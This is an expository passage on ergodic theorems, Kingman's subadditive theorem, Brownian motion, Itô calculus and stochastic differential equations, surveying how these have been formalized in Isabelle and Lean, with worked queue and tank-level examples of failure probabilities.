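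For a function *f*, let Sₙ(x) = f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x). The **time average** from *x* is Sₙ(x)/n, and the **space average** is the integral of *f* with respect to μ. Mathlib's *Birkhoff sums* defines the sum as `birkhoffSum T f n x`.

The two averages can differ. Suppose the backlog stays at 0 or 10 once it gets there, and starts at each with probability 1/2. Every history is constant, so the shift preserves the measure. The space average of the level is 5, but the time average is 0 or 10, each with probability 1/2. The averages differ because the shift maps the event "the level stays at 0" to itself, and this event has probability 1/2. A measure-preserving map T is **ergodic** if every event A with T⁻¹(A) = A has probability 0 or 1.

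### The mean and pointwise theorems

John von Neumann and George Birkhoff proved the two basic ergodic theorems in 1931. By von Neumann's **mean ergodic theorem**, the time averages of a square-integrable function *f* converge in L² to the orthogonal projection of *f* onto the invariant functions, those with g(Tx) = g(x). The averages of an invariant function never change. For a function of the form g(x) − g(Tx), the sum telescopes to g(x) − g(Tⁿx), which tends to 0 in L² when divided by *n*. Every square-integrable function is an L² limit of sums of these two kinds of function.

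Convergence in L² makes large errors unlikely at each late time, but it doesn't guarantee that the time averages converge along a single run. By Birkhoff's **pointwise ergodic theorem**, the time averages of an integrable function *f* converge almost surely to the conditional expectation of *f* given the invariant events. If *T* is ergodic, this limit is the space average of *f*.

A common proof uses the **maximal ergodic inequality**: if *A* is the set of points where Sₙ > 0 for some *n* ≥ 1, then the integral of *f* over *A* is at least 0.

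1. Let Zₙ be the largest of 0, S₁, …, Sₙ, and let Aₙ be the set where Zₙ > 0.
2. Since f(x) + Sₖ(Tx) = Sₖ₊₁(x), the sum f(x) + Zₙ(Tx) is at least each of S₁(x), …, Sₙ₊₁(x). On Aₙ, one of these equals Zₙ(x), so f(x) ≥ Zₙ(x) − Zₙ(Tx).
3. Integrate over Aₙ. The first term gives the full integral of Zₙ, which is 0 elsewhere. The second gives at most the full integral of Zₙ(Tx), which is the same number because *T* preserves μ. The difference is therefore at least 0.
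4. The sets Aₙ grow to *A*, so the inequality holds for *A* too.

Let *T* be ergodic and *f* have mean 0. Take ε > 0 and let *B* be the set where the upper limit of Sₙ/n exceeds ε. Skipping one step does not change this limit, so *B* is invariant and has probability 0 or 1. If it had probability 1, almost every point would have a positive sum of *f* − ε at some time, and the inequality would imply that the mean of *f* − ε is at least 0. That mean is −ε, so *B* has probability 0. The same argument for −*f* gives the lower bound.

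### Kingman's theorem and products of random matrices

Some quantities are not sums over time steps. A **subadditive cocycle** is a family of functions a(n, x) with

a(n + m, x) ≤ a(n, x) + a(m, Tⁿx).

John Kingman proved in 1968 that if *T* is ergodic and a(1, x) is integrable, then a(n, x)/n converges almost surely to a constant, the infimum over *n* of the mean of a(n, x)/n. The constant may be −∞. If it is finite, the convergence also holds in L¹. Birkhoff's theorem is the case where the subadditivity inequality is an equality.

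The main use is for products of random matrices. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the logarithm of the norm is subadditive. Its limiting growth rate per step is the top **Lyapunov exponent**, and the notes *Oseledets Theorem* credit Furstenberg and Kesten with proving that it exists. Oseledets's theorem gives the growth rate in every direction. It provides nested subspaces, which may depend on the run. Vectors grow at different rates if the smallest subspaces containing them differ.

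Suppose a system tracks two quantities. With probability 1/2 a step doubles the error in the first and halves the error in the second, and otherwise it swaps the two errors. The matrices for these steps have norms 2 and 1, so the base-2 logarithm of the norm averages 0.5. Birkhoff's theorem, applied to the separate norms, therefore bounds the error's long-run growth by a factor of √2 per step. But the swaps turn later doublings into halvings, and the true logarithmic growth rate is 0. If a(n, x) is the base-2 logarithm of the norm of the product of the first n matrices, the means of a(n, x)/n for one, two and three steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.417.

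The limit is an infimum, so each of these means is an upper bound on it. If every step also shrinks both errors by 26 percent, which adds −0.434 to the logarithm, the one-step mean is 0.066. This bound is positive, so it doesn't show whether the errors shrink. The three-step mean is −0.018, and because it is negative, the errors almost surely tend to 0. A user could prove this in a proof assistant with Kingman's theorem and eight matrix products.

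### The Isabelle library

The most complete formal treatment is Gouëzel's *Ergodic theory in Isabelle*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs. It proves Birkhoff's theorem, with convergence both almost surely and in L¹, without assuming ergodicity. The proof starts with the function *f* being averaged and subtracts both its conditional expectation given the invariant events and a constant ε > 0. It then uses a maximum argument to show that the Birkhoff sums of the resulting function are unbounded above only on a set of measure 0.

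The entry proves Kingman's theorem by following Michael Steele's 1989 proof. It first subtracts the Birkhoff sum of a(1, x), which makes the cocycle non-positive. It then cuts a long run into blocks of length at most *N* on which a(n, x)/n is close to its lower limit, and subadditivity bounds the whole run by the sum over the blocks. From some points it takes more than *N* steps to get close, and Birkhoff's theorem shows that these points are rare.

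Gouëzel's *Theory Kingman* requires the subadditive inequality to hold at every point, but in practice it often holds only almost everywhere. A separate lemma shows that any cocycle satisfying the inequality almost everywhere agrees almost everywhere with one that satisfies it at every point, so users can still apply the theorem. The limit takes values in the extended reals because it can be −∞.

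Gouëzel and Karlsson (2020), in *Subadditive and multiplicative ergodic theorems*, refine Kingman's theorem. If the limit *L* is finite, there are almost surely infinitely many good times *n* at which, for every ℓ ≤ n,

a(n, x) − a(n − ℓ, T^ℓ x)

differs from Lℓ by at most ℓδ_ℓ, where δ_ℓ tends to 0. For a matrix product, this means that leaving out the first ℓ factors at a good time lowers the logarithm of the norm by almost exactly the expected amount. The upper bound follows from Kingman's theorem, while the lower bound needs a new combinatorial argument. Gouëzel and Karlsson use the result to show that random products of maps that never increase distances move off in a definite direction.

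Gouëzel checked the refinement in Isabelle to test whether proof assistants could handle current research. The entry omits the paper's application to random products because it needs geometric notions that Isabelle lacked. Oseledets's theorem follows from that application, so Isabelle users have the top Lyapunov exponent but not the others.

### Birkhoff's theorem in Lean

Mathlib has had the mean ergodic theorem since 2023. Kudryashov (2023), in *time averages for ergodic theorems*, found the first version of the statement hard to read and proposed a separate definition of the time average, which became Mathlib's `birkhoffAverage`. The theorem is about a linear operator on a Hilbert space, so applying it to a map *T* means using the operator that sends *f* to *f* ∘ *T*.

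The pointwise theorem took longer. Marcello Seri, Marco Lenci and Guillaume Dubach started a project with Gouëzel's guidance at a workshop in July 2023 (Reservoir, *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem in Lean 4*). Their project was still unfinished in May 2024, when Lua Viana Reis completed a separate proof (Silberman's thread *Summer project*, 2024). Viana Reis then asked how to move the proof to Mathlib (*Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem*, 2024).

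A year later Oliver Butterley spent hours updating the proof to the current Mathlib. Butterley also removed the unnecessary assumption that the function is measurable. In Mathlib, an integrable function need only equal a measurable function almost everywhere, so the final step now replaces it with a measurable version, whose time averages are the same almost everywhere. Reservoir's *BirkhoffErgodicThm* (2025) lists a June 2025 release of this proof, and Butterley submitted it to Mathlib in July.

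In December 2025 Viana Reis was working on a different proof, described in a thread begun by Kudryashov (2023), *Birkhoff ergodic theorem*. The proof uses the maximal inequality to show that the functions whose averages converge form a closed set in L¹, and then extends convergence from the two easy kinds of function in von Neumann's proof to all integrable ones. It applies directly to vector-valued functions, such as the levels of several queues. According to Morrison's *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem*, a benchmark problem for automatic provers, Mathlib had the pointwise theorem by July 2026. Users with an older version of Mathlib still need a downstream package.

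There seems to be no public Lean proof of Kingman's theorem. In 2024 Viana Reis listed it among the results worth adding. Gouëzel recommended Steele's proof, which takes less than two pages and relies on Birkhoff's theorem.

### A machine-written proof about several maps

*A Blueprint for the Formalization of Norm-Variation of Multiple Ergodic Averages* (van Doorn, Durcik and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger Lean proof. It concerns time averages of products such as f₁(T₁ⁱx) f₂(T₂ⁱx), for commuting measure-preserving maps T₁, …, Tₙ. Furstenberg used averages of this kind in 1977 to reprove Szemerédi's theorem on arithmetic progressions, and Tao proved in 2007 that they converge in norm. Whether they converge almost everywhere was still open for two maps in May 2026, according to *Towards formalizing variation estimates for commuting transformations* (van Doorn, 2026).

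The new theorem bounds how much the averages can fluctuate before they settle. For a single map and a function of L² norm 1, a 1996 result limits the sum of squared changes between successive chosen times to 625, so the average can change by 0.1 or more at most 62,500 times. For two maps and functions of L⁴ norm 1, the new theorem limits this sum to 2⁶⁸⁸, which allows about 10²⁰⁹ such changes. This bound is far too large to use, but it is explicit and doesn't depend on the system.

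People made all the mathematical decisions and wrote the first draft of the blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof. They wrote the Lean statements of the two main theorems and their definitions by hand. Language models computed the constants, filled in routine cases and wrote nearly all the remaining Lean code in one week under human supervision. Two prerequisites already existed in Lean, one of them written by hand.

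The blueprint's format helped because each proof could use only earlier results or facts close to those in Mathlib, and every inequality had a named, explicit constant. The team also wrote the instructions to keep models from straying from the task or writing trivial wrappers instead of doing it. Lean exposed a few wrong constants in intermediate statements, which the team corrected. Van Doorn and colleagues did not thoroughly check all the machine-written informal proofs by hand. They accept that some may contain small errors, since Lean has verified the formal versions. Formalizing Kingman's theorem looks like a small task compared with this project.

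### From a Markov chain to the shift

To apply Birkhoff's theorem to the held backlog, let the points be infinite histories and let *T* be the shift, which drops the first level of a history. Let P_π be the trajectory measure when the starting level is drawn from the invariant distribution π. The shift preserves P_π because the level after one step still has distribution π and the rest of the history follows the same kernel.

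To show that the shift is ergodic, take an invariant event *A* and let h(k) be its probability from level *k*. *A* doesn't depend on any finite part of the history, so by Lévy's upward theorem h(Xₙ) almost surely tends to 1 if *A* happens and to 0 otherwise. The held backlog almost surely visits every level infinitely often, so h(Xₙ) can converge only if *h* is constant, and that constant must be 0 or 1.

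Birkhoff's theorem now gives the limit for P_π-almost every history. Since π gives level 3 probability 0.045, any set of histories that has positive probability when the chain starts at level 3 also has positive probability under P_π. The limit is therefore almost surely the same when the chain starts at level 3.

| Step | Isabelle | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| trajectory measure | Hölzl | Mathlib |
| the shift preserves the measure | independent, identically distributed sequences | none reported |
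| the shift is ergodic | independent, identically distributed sequences | none reported |
| Birkhoff's theorem | Gouëzel | Mathlib |

The Isabelle proof that independent sequences are ergodic uses Kolmogorov's zero–one law, by which an event that doesn't depend on any finite number of the variables has probability 0 or 1. The proof covers the coin flips that drive the backlog, but not the backlog's levels, which are dependent. In Lean, the user would have to prove both middle steps, although Lévy's theorem is already in Mathlib.

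This one average can also be proved without ergodic theory. Each visit to 0 starts a new cycle, and the cycles are independent with the same distribution. A cycle has 1.75 steps on average, and an average of about 0.00037 steps per cycle are at level 10 or above. Applying the strong law of large numbers to both quantities gives a long-run average of 0.00037/1.75, or about 0.00021. The user must prove that the cycles are independent.

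### How often and whether

If a step takes six minutes, the held backlog spends less than two hours a year at level 10 or above. It still reaches level 10 with probability 1, after about 87 days on average. Each visit lasts 2.5 steps on average, and a new visit begins about every 12,000 steps.

A small long-run average therefore does not show that a system is safe. If the system is ergodic and the average is positive, it eventually fails with probability 1. Gouëzel proves that almost every point eventually enters any given set of positive measure, and for the held backlog the histories that start at 10 or above form such a set. An average of 0 does not rule out failure either. The stopped backlog almost surely empties, so the fraction of time it spends at 10 or above tends to 0, but it reaches 10 with probability 0.00245.

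The average does give a bound over a fixed number of steps. If the held backlog starts from π, the expected number of bad steps in 1,000 is 0.21, so the probability of at least one is at most 0.21. The certificate based on expected hitting times gave a bound of 0.050 starting from level 3. The maximal inequality also bounds the fraction of bad steps at all times. Applied to the indicator of the bad levels minus 0.01, it shows that, starting from π, the probability that this fraction ever exceeds 1 percent is at most 0.021.

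Birkhoff's theorem gives no bound on how long a run must be before its average is close to the limit. About 62 percent of runs of 10,000 steps from level 3 never reach level 10, so an operator who estimates the fraction from one such run will probably get exactly 0.

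## Modelling continuous noise with Brownian motion and stochastic differential equations

The fluid level in a tank fluctuates at every moment, so a one-step kernel like the backlog's cannot describe it. Brownian motion is the usual model for this kind of noise. Stochastic differential equations use it to describe systems that also drift or respond to their own state.

### Brownian motion and its normal distributions

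A process *B* indexed by the times *t* ≥ 0 is a **Brownian motion** if its paths are almost surely continuous and its values at any finite set of times have a joint normal distribution with mean 0 and

cov(B_s, B_t) = min(s, t).

For *s* < *t*, the increment B_t − B_s therefore has variance *t* − 2*s* + *s* = *t* − *s*. Increments over disjoint intervals are jointly normal with covariance 0, so they are independent.

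Degenne and colleagues use this definition in Lean, and most of their work went into proving that such a process exists. When they began, Mathlib defined the normal distribution only on the real line. They call a measure on a Banach space Gaussian if its image under every continuous linear functional is normal, and they prove that its mean and covariance determine it.

The construction applies a suitable matrix to *n* independent standard normal variables to get a normal distribution on ℝⁿ with covariance matrix *C*. Such a matrix exists if *C* is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀCx ≥ 0 for every vector *x*. For Brownian motion, the entry of *C* for times *s* and *t* is min(s, t). With times 1 and 2 and x = (a, b), xᵀCx is a² + 2ab + 2b² = (a + b)² + b², which is never negative. For any times, min(s, t) is the length of the overlap between the intervals [0, s] and [0, t], so it equals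 the integral of the product of their indicator functions. Then xᵀCx is the integral of the square of a weighted sum of indicator functions, so it cannot be negative.

Dropping some of the times is a linear map, so it sends a Gaussian measure to a Gaussian measure with the covariances of the remaining times. The distributions are therefore consistent, and the Kolmogorov extension theorem gives a measure on the space of all functions of time.

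### Making the paths continuous

A process can have the joint distributions of Brownian motion without having continuous paths. Suppose we add 1 to a Brownian motion at a single random time *U*, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The value at any fixed time almost surely stays the same, so the joint distributions don't change, but every path now has a jump. The construction therefore looks for a **modification** of the process, meaning a process that almost surely agrees with it at each fixed time, that has continuous paths.

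The **Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem** provides it. Suppose that a process *X* on the time interval [0, 1] satisfies

E|X_t − X_s|ᵖ ≤ M |t − s|^q

for some *p* > 0 and *q* > 1. Then *X* has a modification whose paths are Hölder continuous of every order γ < (*q* − 1)/*p*, which means that the value changes by at most a constant times |t − s|^γ between *s* and *t*.

The textbook proof divides the interval into 2ⁿ equal pieces. By Markov's inequality, the change over one piece exceeds 2^(−γn) with probability at most M·2^((γp − q)n), so the probability that this happens on at least one piece is at most M·2^((1 + γp − q)n). The sum of these bounds over n is finite when γ < (q − 1)/p. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely, the change over every piece is at most 2^(−γn) for all but finitely many n. The path is then Hölder continuous on the fractions k/2ⁿ, and extending it to the times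 in between gives the modification.

A normal variable with variance *v* has fourth moment 3v², so

E|B_t − B_s|⁴ = 3 (t − s)².

The theorem applies with *p* = 4, *q* = 2 and *M* = 3, and gives every order below 1/4. The second moment, *t* − *s*, is not enough, because it gives only *q* = 1. If *N_t* counts arrivals at a rate of 1 per unit of time, *N_t* − *t* has the same second moment as Brownian motion, but it jumps at every arrival. Its fourth moment over a time *h* is *h* + 3*h*², which is much larger than *h*² when *h* is small.

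Using higher moments of Brownian motion's increments proves that its paths are Hölder continuous of higher order. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem applies with *p* = 2*n* and *q* = *n*, and gives every order below (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). Degenne and colleagues use all the even moments and get every order below 1/2.

The Lean proof by Degenne and colleagues follows a 2023 generalization by Krätschmer and Urusov, which allows time to be any space that can be covered by suitably few small balls. In *d* dimensions the condition becomes *q* > *d*. The proof uses chaining, as does the proof of Dudley's integral bound. A union bound over all pairs of points in a cover with *N* points would involve up to *N*² pairs and require *q* > 2*d*. A combinatorial lemma reduces this to about 2*N* pairs and adds a logarithmic factor that does not affect the condition. The published proof used an inequality that holds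 only for *p* ≥ 1, so Degenne and colleagues added an argument for smaller *p*.

Combining the modifications for different orders also took unexpected work. The combined process is measurable only if the event "two modifications agree at all times" is measurable, which does not follow in general from the theorem's statement. The Lean theorem therefore also states that each modification is built from limits along a countable set of times, which is enough to prove measurability.

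### Properties proved and still missing

The project reached its goal in July 2025, after three weeks of preparation and three weeks of open collaboration (Degenne 2025, *Second phase of the project*). A month earlier, Degenne (2025, *If it looks like a duck*) had asked how to make sure that the formal object really was Brownian motion. As one answer, the team then proved that any almost surely continuous process with independent increments is a Brownian motion if its value at each time *t* is normal with mean 0 and variance *t*. They also proved that B_(ct)/√c and tB_(1/t) are Brownian motions and that B_t/*t* almost surely tends to 0.

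Degenne and colleagues left several standard facts for later. The state of these facts in November 2026 was as follows.

| Fact left for later in 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|
| *B* is a martingale | follows from Coelho's Itô integral with integrand 1 |
| only Brownian motion is continuous and makes both *B* and B² − *t* martingales | proved by Coelho |
| paths are nowhere differentiable | a hypothesis in Coelho's library, not derived |
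| *B* restarts afresh at stopping times (the strong Markov property) | no proof reported by Coelho or the Brownian motion project |

The second fact is **Lévy's characterisation**. Coelho proves that if an adapted process *M* starts at 0 and has continuous paths, and both *M* and M² − *t* are local martingales, then *M* is a Brownian motion whose increments are independent of the past. Continuity is needed because N_t − *t* satisfies both martingale conditions but is not a Brownian motion.

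The strong Markov property matters for safety because it leads to the reflection principle. By this principle, the chance that *B* reaches a level *a* > 0 by time *t* is twice the chance that it is above *a* at time *t*. Suppose a fluid level has noise of variance 0.84 per unit of time, and an operator reads 9.5 at the start and end of one unit. The probability that the level reached 10 in between is exp(−2 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.84), or about 0.55. The usual derivation of this formula uses the reflection principle, which Coelho proves for lattice paths but not for Brownian motion.

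Isabelle has Immler's proof of the extension theorem and a proof of the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem for processes indexed by real time, which uses the subdivision argument above. Degenne and colleagues found Isabelle code for Brownian motion that seemed unfinished in 2025. Keskin's martingale library does not cover stochastic integration.

### Why an ordinary integral fails

If a trader holds φ_s shares at time *s* and the price moves like *B*, the trader's gain should be an integral of φ against *B*. The natural way to define this integral is to divide [0, T] into *n* pieces, multiply the holding in each piece by the price change, add the products and let *n* grow. This gives an ordinary integral if the price has finite variation, meaning that the sums of its absolute changes stay bounded.

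Brownian motion has infinite variation. If [0, 1] is split into n equal pieces, the absolute changes over the pieces add up to √(2n/π) on average, which is about 25 for a thousand pieces and 798 for a million. If a share price followed Brownian motion, a trader who knew the sign of each change in advance could earn the sum of the absolute changes by holding 1 or −1 shares, so bounded holdings can give unbounded gains as n grows.

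The sum of the squared changes over [0, t], however, converges to *t*, which is called the **quadratic variation** of Brownian motion. With n equal pieces, the sum has mean *t* and mean squared error exactly 2t²/n, as Coelho proves in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*. Each piece of length Δ contributes 3Δ² − Δ² = 2Δ² to this error, where the 3 comes from the fourth moment of a normal variable. For *t* = 1 and a thousand pieces, the sum is typically within about 0.045 of 1. The quadratic variation of a smooth function is 0.

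Because of the quadratic variation, it matters where in each piece we evaluate the integrand. For the integral of *B* against itself, write B_k for the value at the start of piece *k* and use

B_k (B_{k+1} − B_k) = ½ (B_{k+1}² − B_k² − (B_{k+1} − B_k)²).

Adding over the pieces gives ½(B_T² − B_0²) minus half the sum of the squared changes. As the pieces shrink, this tends to ½(B_T² − B_0² − T). Using the value at the end of each piece instead gives a limit of ½(B_T² − B_0² + T). Ordinary calculus would give ½(B_T² − B_0²) in both cases. The Itô integral uses the starting value, so the trader's holding depends only on what the trader already knows.

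### The Itô integral

The construction starts with **simple processes**, which hold an amount ξ_k from time t_k to t_{k+1}, where ξ_k is bounded and known at time t_k. The integral is the sum of the terms ξ_k(B_{t_{k+1}} − B_{t_k}). Each increment has mean 0 and is independent of everything known at t_k, so the products of different terms average to 0 and

E[(∫ φ dB)²] = Σ_k E[ξ_k²] (t_{k+1} − t_k) = E ∫ φ_s² ds.

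Suppose the trader holds 1 share from time 0 to 1, then 2 shares until time 3 if *B* is positive at time 1 and none otherwise. The mean square of the gain is 1 × 1 + (½ × 4) × 2 = 5.

This equation, the **Itô isometry**, means that the integral preserves distances. If simple processes approach φ in mean square over time and outcomes, their integrals form a Cauchy sequence in L², and the integral of φ is defined as their limit. This covers every predictable φ with E∫φ² finite, provided that simple processes can approximate every such φ.

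To prove that simple processes are dense in the L² space of predictable processes, Coelho takes a predictable ψ that is orthogonal to every simple process. The integral of ψ is then 0 over each of the products (s, t] × *A* that generate the predictable sigma-algebra. It is therefore 0 over every predictable set, so ψ is 0 almost everywhere. Because Coelho restricts the measure to predictable sets before forming the L² space, every limit in that space is predictable without a separate proof.

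The integral of *B* against itself is the limit above, ½(B_T² − B_0² − T). This agrees with the isometry when B_0 = 0, since ½(B_T² − T) has mean square ¼ × 2T² = T²/2, which equals the integral of E[B_s²] = *s* from 0 to *T*.

The integral up to an earlier time *t* is the conditional expectation of the integral up to *T*, given the information at time *t*. Coelho proves this for simple processes and extends it to all integrands by continuity, so the integral is a martingale in its upper limit.

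The L² construction determines the integral at each time only up to events of probability 0, so it does not guarantee continuous paths. The Brownian motion package provides a continuous-time maximal inequality, which bounds the largest difference between two approximating integrals at any time in the interval. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a suitable sequence of approximations almost surely converges uniformly, so the limit is continuous. To keep the process adapted, Coelho adds the events of probability 0 to the filtration.

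By November the library also covered unbounded adapted integrands with continuous paths, such as exp(B_s²), whose mean square is infinite from time 1/4 on. The proof cuts the integrand off at larger and larger values and joins the resulting integrals. The integral is then only a local martingale.

### Itô's formula

For a twice continuously differentiable function *f*, **Itô's formula** states that

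f(B_T) − f(B_0) = ∫₀ᵀ f′(B_s) dB_s + ½ ∫₀ᵀ f″(B_s) ds.

The last term is missing from ordinary calculus. With f(x) = x², the formula gives the integral of *B* against itself again.

The proof expands f(B_{k+1}) − f(B_k) by Taylor's theorem on each piece. The sum of the first-order terms approximates the stochastic integral. The second-order terms contain the squared changes, which behave like the lengths of the pieces, so their sum tends to the integral of ½f″. If the third derivative is bounded, each remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the change, and its mean square is of order (T/n)³. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean square of the sum of the remainders is at most of order n² × (T/n)³, which tends to 0.

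Coelho has proved several versions of the formula.

| Version | Hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | *f* has three bounded derivatives | the formula holds almost surely at time *T*, for some integrand |
| November 2026 | f(t, x) has partial derivatives up to f_tt, f_tx and f_xxx that grow at most like exp(λ\|x\|) | the same, with the integrand named as f_x(s, B_s) |
| November 2026 | *f* is twice continuously differentiable | at each time, *f* minus the ordinary integral almost surely equals a continuous local martingale |
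| November 2026, Itô processes | *f* is twice continuously differentiable, and the coefficients are adapted with every path continuous | the formula holds almost surely at all times up to *T* at once |

All versions assume that Brownian motion has continuous paths. The June version excludes even f(x) = x², because its first derivative is unbounded, so Coelho proved the integral of *B* against itself directly. The Lean theorem printed in the June paper states that some integrand makes the equation true, without identifying it as f′(B).

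The last row concerns an **Itô process**

X_t = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ b_s ds + ∫₀ᵗ σ_s dB_s,

where *b* is the drift, σ the size of the noise and x₀ a fixed starting value. On average, V(X_t) then changes at the rate b V′ + ½σ² V″. A supermartingale certificate in continuous time is a non-negative function *V* for which this rate is never positive, just as PV ≤ V in discrete time.

A fluid level that starts at 3 and moves with the same mean and variance as the stopped backlog follows X_t = 3 − 0.4t + √0.84 B_t, because each step of the backlog has mean −0.4 and variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For V(x) = exp(r(x − 10)), the expected rate of change of V(X_t) is (−0.4r + 0.42r²)V(X_t), which is 0 when r = 0.4/0.42, or about 0.952. The level therefore ever reaches 10 with probability at most V(3) = exp(−6.67), or about 0.0013.

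In Lean, a user can get this bound from Ville's inequality in discrete time. V(X_t) is a constant times exp(λB_t − λ²t/2) for a fixed λ, which is a martingale along any increasing sequence of times because the increments of *B* are normal and independent. Applying the inequality on finer and finer grids then gives the bound for the whole continuous path.

### Changing the drift

The bound exp(−6.67) is the exact probability for the fluid level, which we can show by reversing its drift. **Girsanov's theorem** reweights the outcomes so that a process with one drift has the distribution of a process with another. Coelho proves it for a drift θ that is predictable and bounded. For a fixed horizon *T*, the new measure *Q* has density

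exp(−∫₀ᵀ θ_s dB_s − ½ ∫₀ᵀ θ_s² ds)

with respect to the original one, and under *Q* the process B_t + ∫₀ᵗ θ_s ds is a Brownian motion up to time *T*, with increments independent of the past. Its paths are almost surely continuous if those of *B* are.

With θ = −0.8/√0.84, the fluid level has drift +0.4 under *Q*. The density exp(0.952(X_T − 3)) is a martingale in *T*, so by optional stopping its conditional mean when the level first reaches 10 is exp(0.952 × 7) = exp(6.67). The original probability of reaching 10 by time *T* is therefore exp(−6.67) times the probability under *Q*. As *T* grows, the probability under *Q* tends to 1 because the level drifts upwards, so the original probability tends to exp(−6.67).

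According to *formal-mathfin*, the library's documentation, *Q* depends on the horizon, and no single measure works for every horizon. The calculation above therefore has to take the limit at the end. In this example, a single measure for all horizons could not have a density with respect to the original measure, because the level almost surely tends to −∞ under the original measure and would tend to +∞ under the new one.

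Many textbooks replace the bound on θ with Novikov's condition, which requires only that the mean of exp(½∫θ²) be finite. Coelho's library assumes that version without proving it.

Coelho proves a related theorem, **martingale representation**. If every path of *B* is continuous, then any square-integrable quantity *H* that depends only on the path of *B* up to time *T* equals its mean plus the integral of a unique φ against *B*. For example, B_T² is *T* plus the integral of 2B_s against *B*. In finance, φ is the holding that reproduces the payoff *H*. The theorem shows that this holding exists but gives no formula for it. A formula would need the Clark–Ocone theorem, which is not yet in the library.

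### Stochastic differential equations

If a valve opens wider as the tank fills, the drift depends on the level. A **stochastic differential equation**

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB

is shorthand for the statement that *X* is an Itô process with drift b(X_t) and noise σ(X_t). For a valve that pulls the level back towards 3, one could take b(x) = −0.5(x − 3) and σ = 0.9.

Coelho assumes that *b* and σ are Lipschitz, meaning that |b(x) − b(y)| ≤ L_b|x − y| and |σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ L_σ|x − y| for some constants L_b and L_σ. In the valve example, L_b = 0.5 and L_σ = 0. An outflow that grew like the square of the level would not be Lipschitz. The proof uses the **Picard map**, which substitutes a trial process into the right-hand side of the equation to give a new process. If T·L_b + √T·L_σ < 1, which for the valve means *T* < 2, the map brings any two trial processes closer together and has exactly one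 fixed point.

For longer horizons, Coelho shows that enough repetitions bring the processes closer, because the bound after *k* repetitions contains a factor of 1/k!. For instance, 10ᵏ/k! first falls below 1 at *k* = 25. The equation therefore has exactly one solution in the space of square-integrable predictable processes on every horizon.

This does not yet give a safety theorem. The space treats two processes as equal if they differ only on a set of time–outcome pairs of measure 0, such as a single moment in every history. Changing the level at a single moment can change whether it ever reaches 10, so the probability of reaching 10 is not well defined for this kind of solution. Coelho turns the solution into a process with actual paths only on the short horizons, and has not proved that two solutions with continuous paths agree. In ordinary mathematics, substituting the solution into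 the right-hand side again gives a continuous version, because both integrals there have one.

Some equations have explicit solutions, which avoid the difficulty. Coelho proves directly that the path of the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of a share price, satisfies its equation at all times at once. The library does not connect this path to the Picard solution, however. The fluid level with constant drift also has an explicit solution. The valve's drift is unbounded, so the library's Girsanov theorem does not cover it.

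### Integrators other than Brownian motion

If jobs arrive at a machine at 3 per hour, the number of arrivals minus 3*t* is a martingale with jumps. An integral against it would describe, for example, the cost of arrivals when each job's cost depends on the current backlog. Coelho's integral is defined only for Brownian motion as the integrator, while the Brownian motion project aims for integrals against any **semimartingale**, the sum of a local martingale *M* and a process *A* of finite variation. The semimartingale's paths may jump but must be right-continuous and have left limits.

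The integral against *A* is an ordinary integral along each path. For *M*, the project plans an isometry that replaces the length of a time interval with the growth of ⟨M⟩, the **predictable quadratic variation**. ⟨M⟩ is the increasing predictable process, starting at 0, for which M² − ⟨M⟩ is a local martingale. It equals *t* for Brownian motion and 3*t* for the arrivals. In discrete time, ⟨M⟩ is the sum of the conditional variances of the steps. In continuous time, its existence follows from the Doob–Meyer theorem, the continuous counterpart of Doob's decomposition. UCLA's *MATH 275D notes* call the construction rather difficult.

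*Stochastic integrals in Lean*, the slides from a project meeting on 30 January 2026, describes the Doob–Meyer theorem as "basically not started". The team had defined local martingales and simple processes and proved optional sampling for continuous-time martingales. Doob's inequalities were in progress, and the proof that hitting times are stopping times in continuous time was in progress or stalled. For the finite-variation part, the team needed integrals against signed measures, which Mathlib lacked. Gouëzel was working on the underlying theory of vector-valued measures.

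By June, the project's plan, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, stated Itô's formula for functions of several continuous semimartingales but did not prove it. The plan still listed the proof of the isometry as a task.

Coelho avoids the hardest part of this programme because the quadratic variation of Brownian motion is just *t*. In November, Coelho proved that the library's integral has the properties by which the Brownian motion package characterizes a stochastic integral, so general results about such integrals apply to it. Itô's formula for functions of two Itô processes is still missing, apart from the product rule.

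### Replacing the backlog by a diffusion

Engineers often replace a queue with a continuous process, called a diffusion, that has the same mean and variance per unit of time, because diffusions have simpler formulas. The fluid level above is the diffusion for the backlog without stopping. Its calculated chance of ever rising by 7 was 0.0013, about half the true probability for the backlog, which is (3/7)⁷, or 0.0027.

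The error depends on the drift and on how rare the event is.

| Chance of rising and falling per step | Event | Exact probability | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | ever rising by 100 | 0.0183 | 0.0183 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | ever rising by 7 | 0.00266 | 0.00127 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | ever rising by 20 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both probabilities have the form exp(−r × height). For the backlog, *r* solves 0.3eʳ + 0.7e⁻ʳ = 1, which gives log(7/3), or about 0.847. Taking logarithms and expanding in powers of *r* gives −0.4*r* + 0.42*r*² + … = 0. The diffusion uses only the first two terms, which contain the mean and the variance, so its *r* is about 0.952. For any walk with steps of ±1 and a downward drift, the diffusion's *r* is too large, so it understates the risk. The held backlog needs a different fluid model, with a term that pushes the level up at 0. Coelho's theorem on Lipschitz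 equations does not cover that model.

To justify the diffusion in a proof assistant, a user would first look for **Donsker's invariance principle**, which states that the path of a random walk with *n* steps per unit of time, each of size 1/√n, converges in distribution to Brownian motion as *n* grows. Coelho lists the theorem as not formalized. The central limit theorem in Isabelle concerns only the distribution at a single time, as does Coelho's proof that share prices in a binomial tree converge to the Black–Scholes model. Donsker's theorem also requires a bound on how much the path can oscillate between chosen times.

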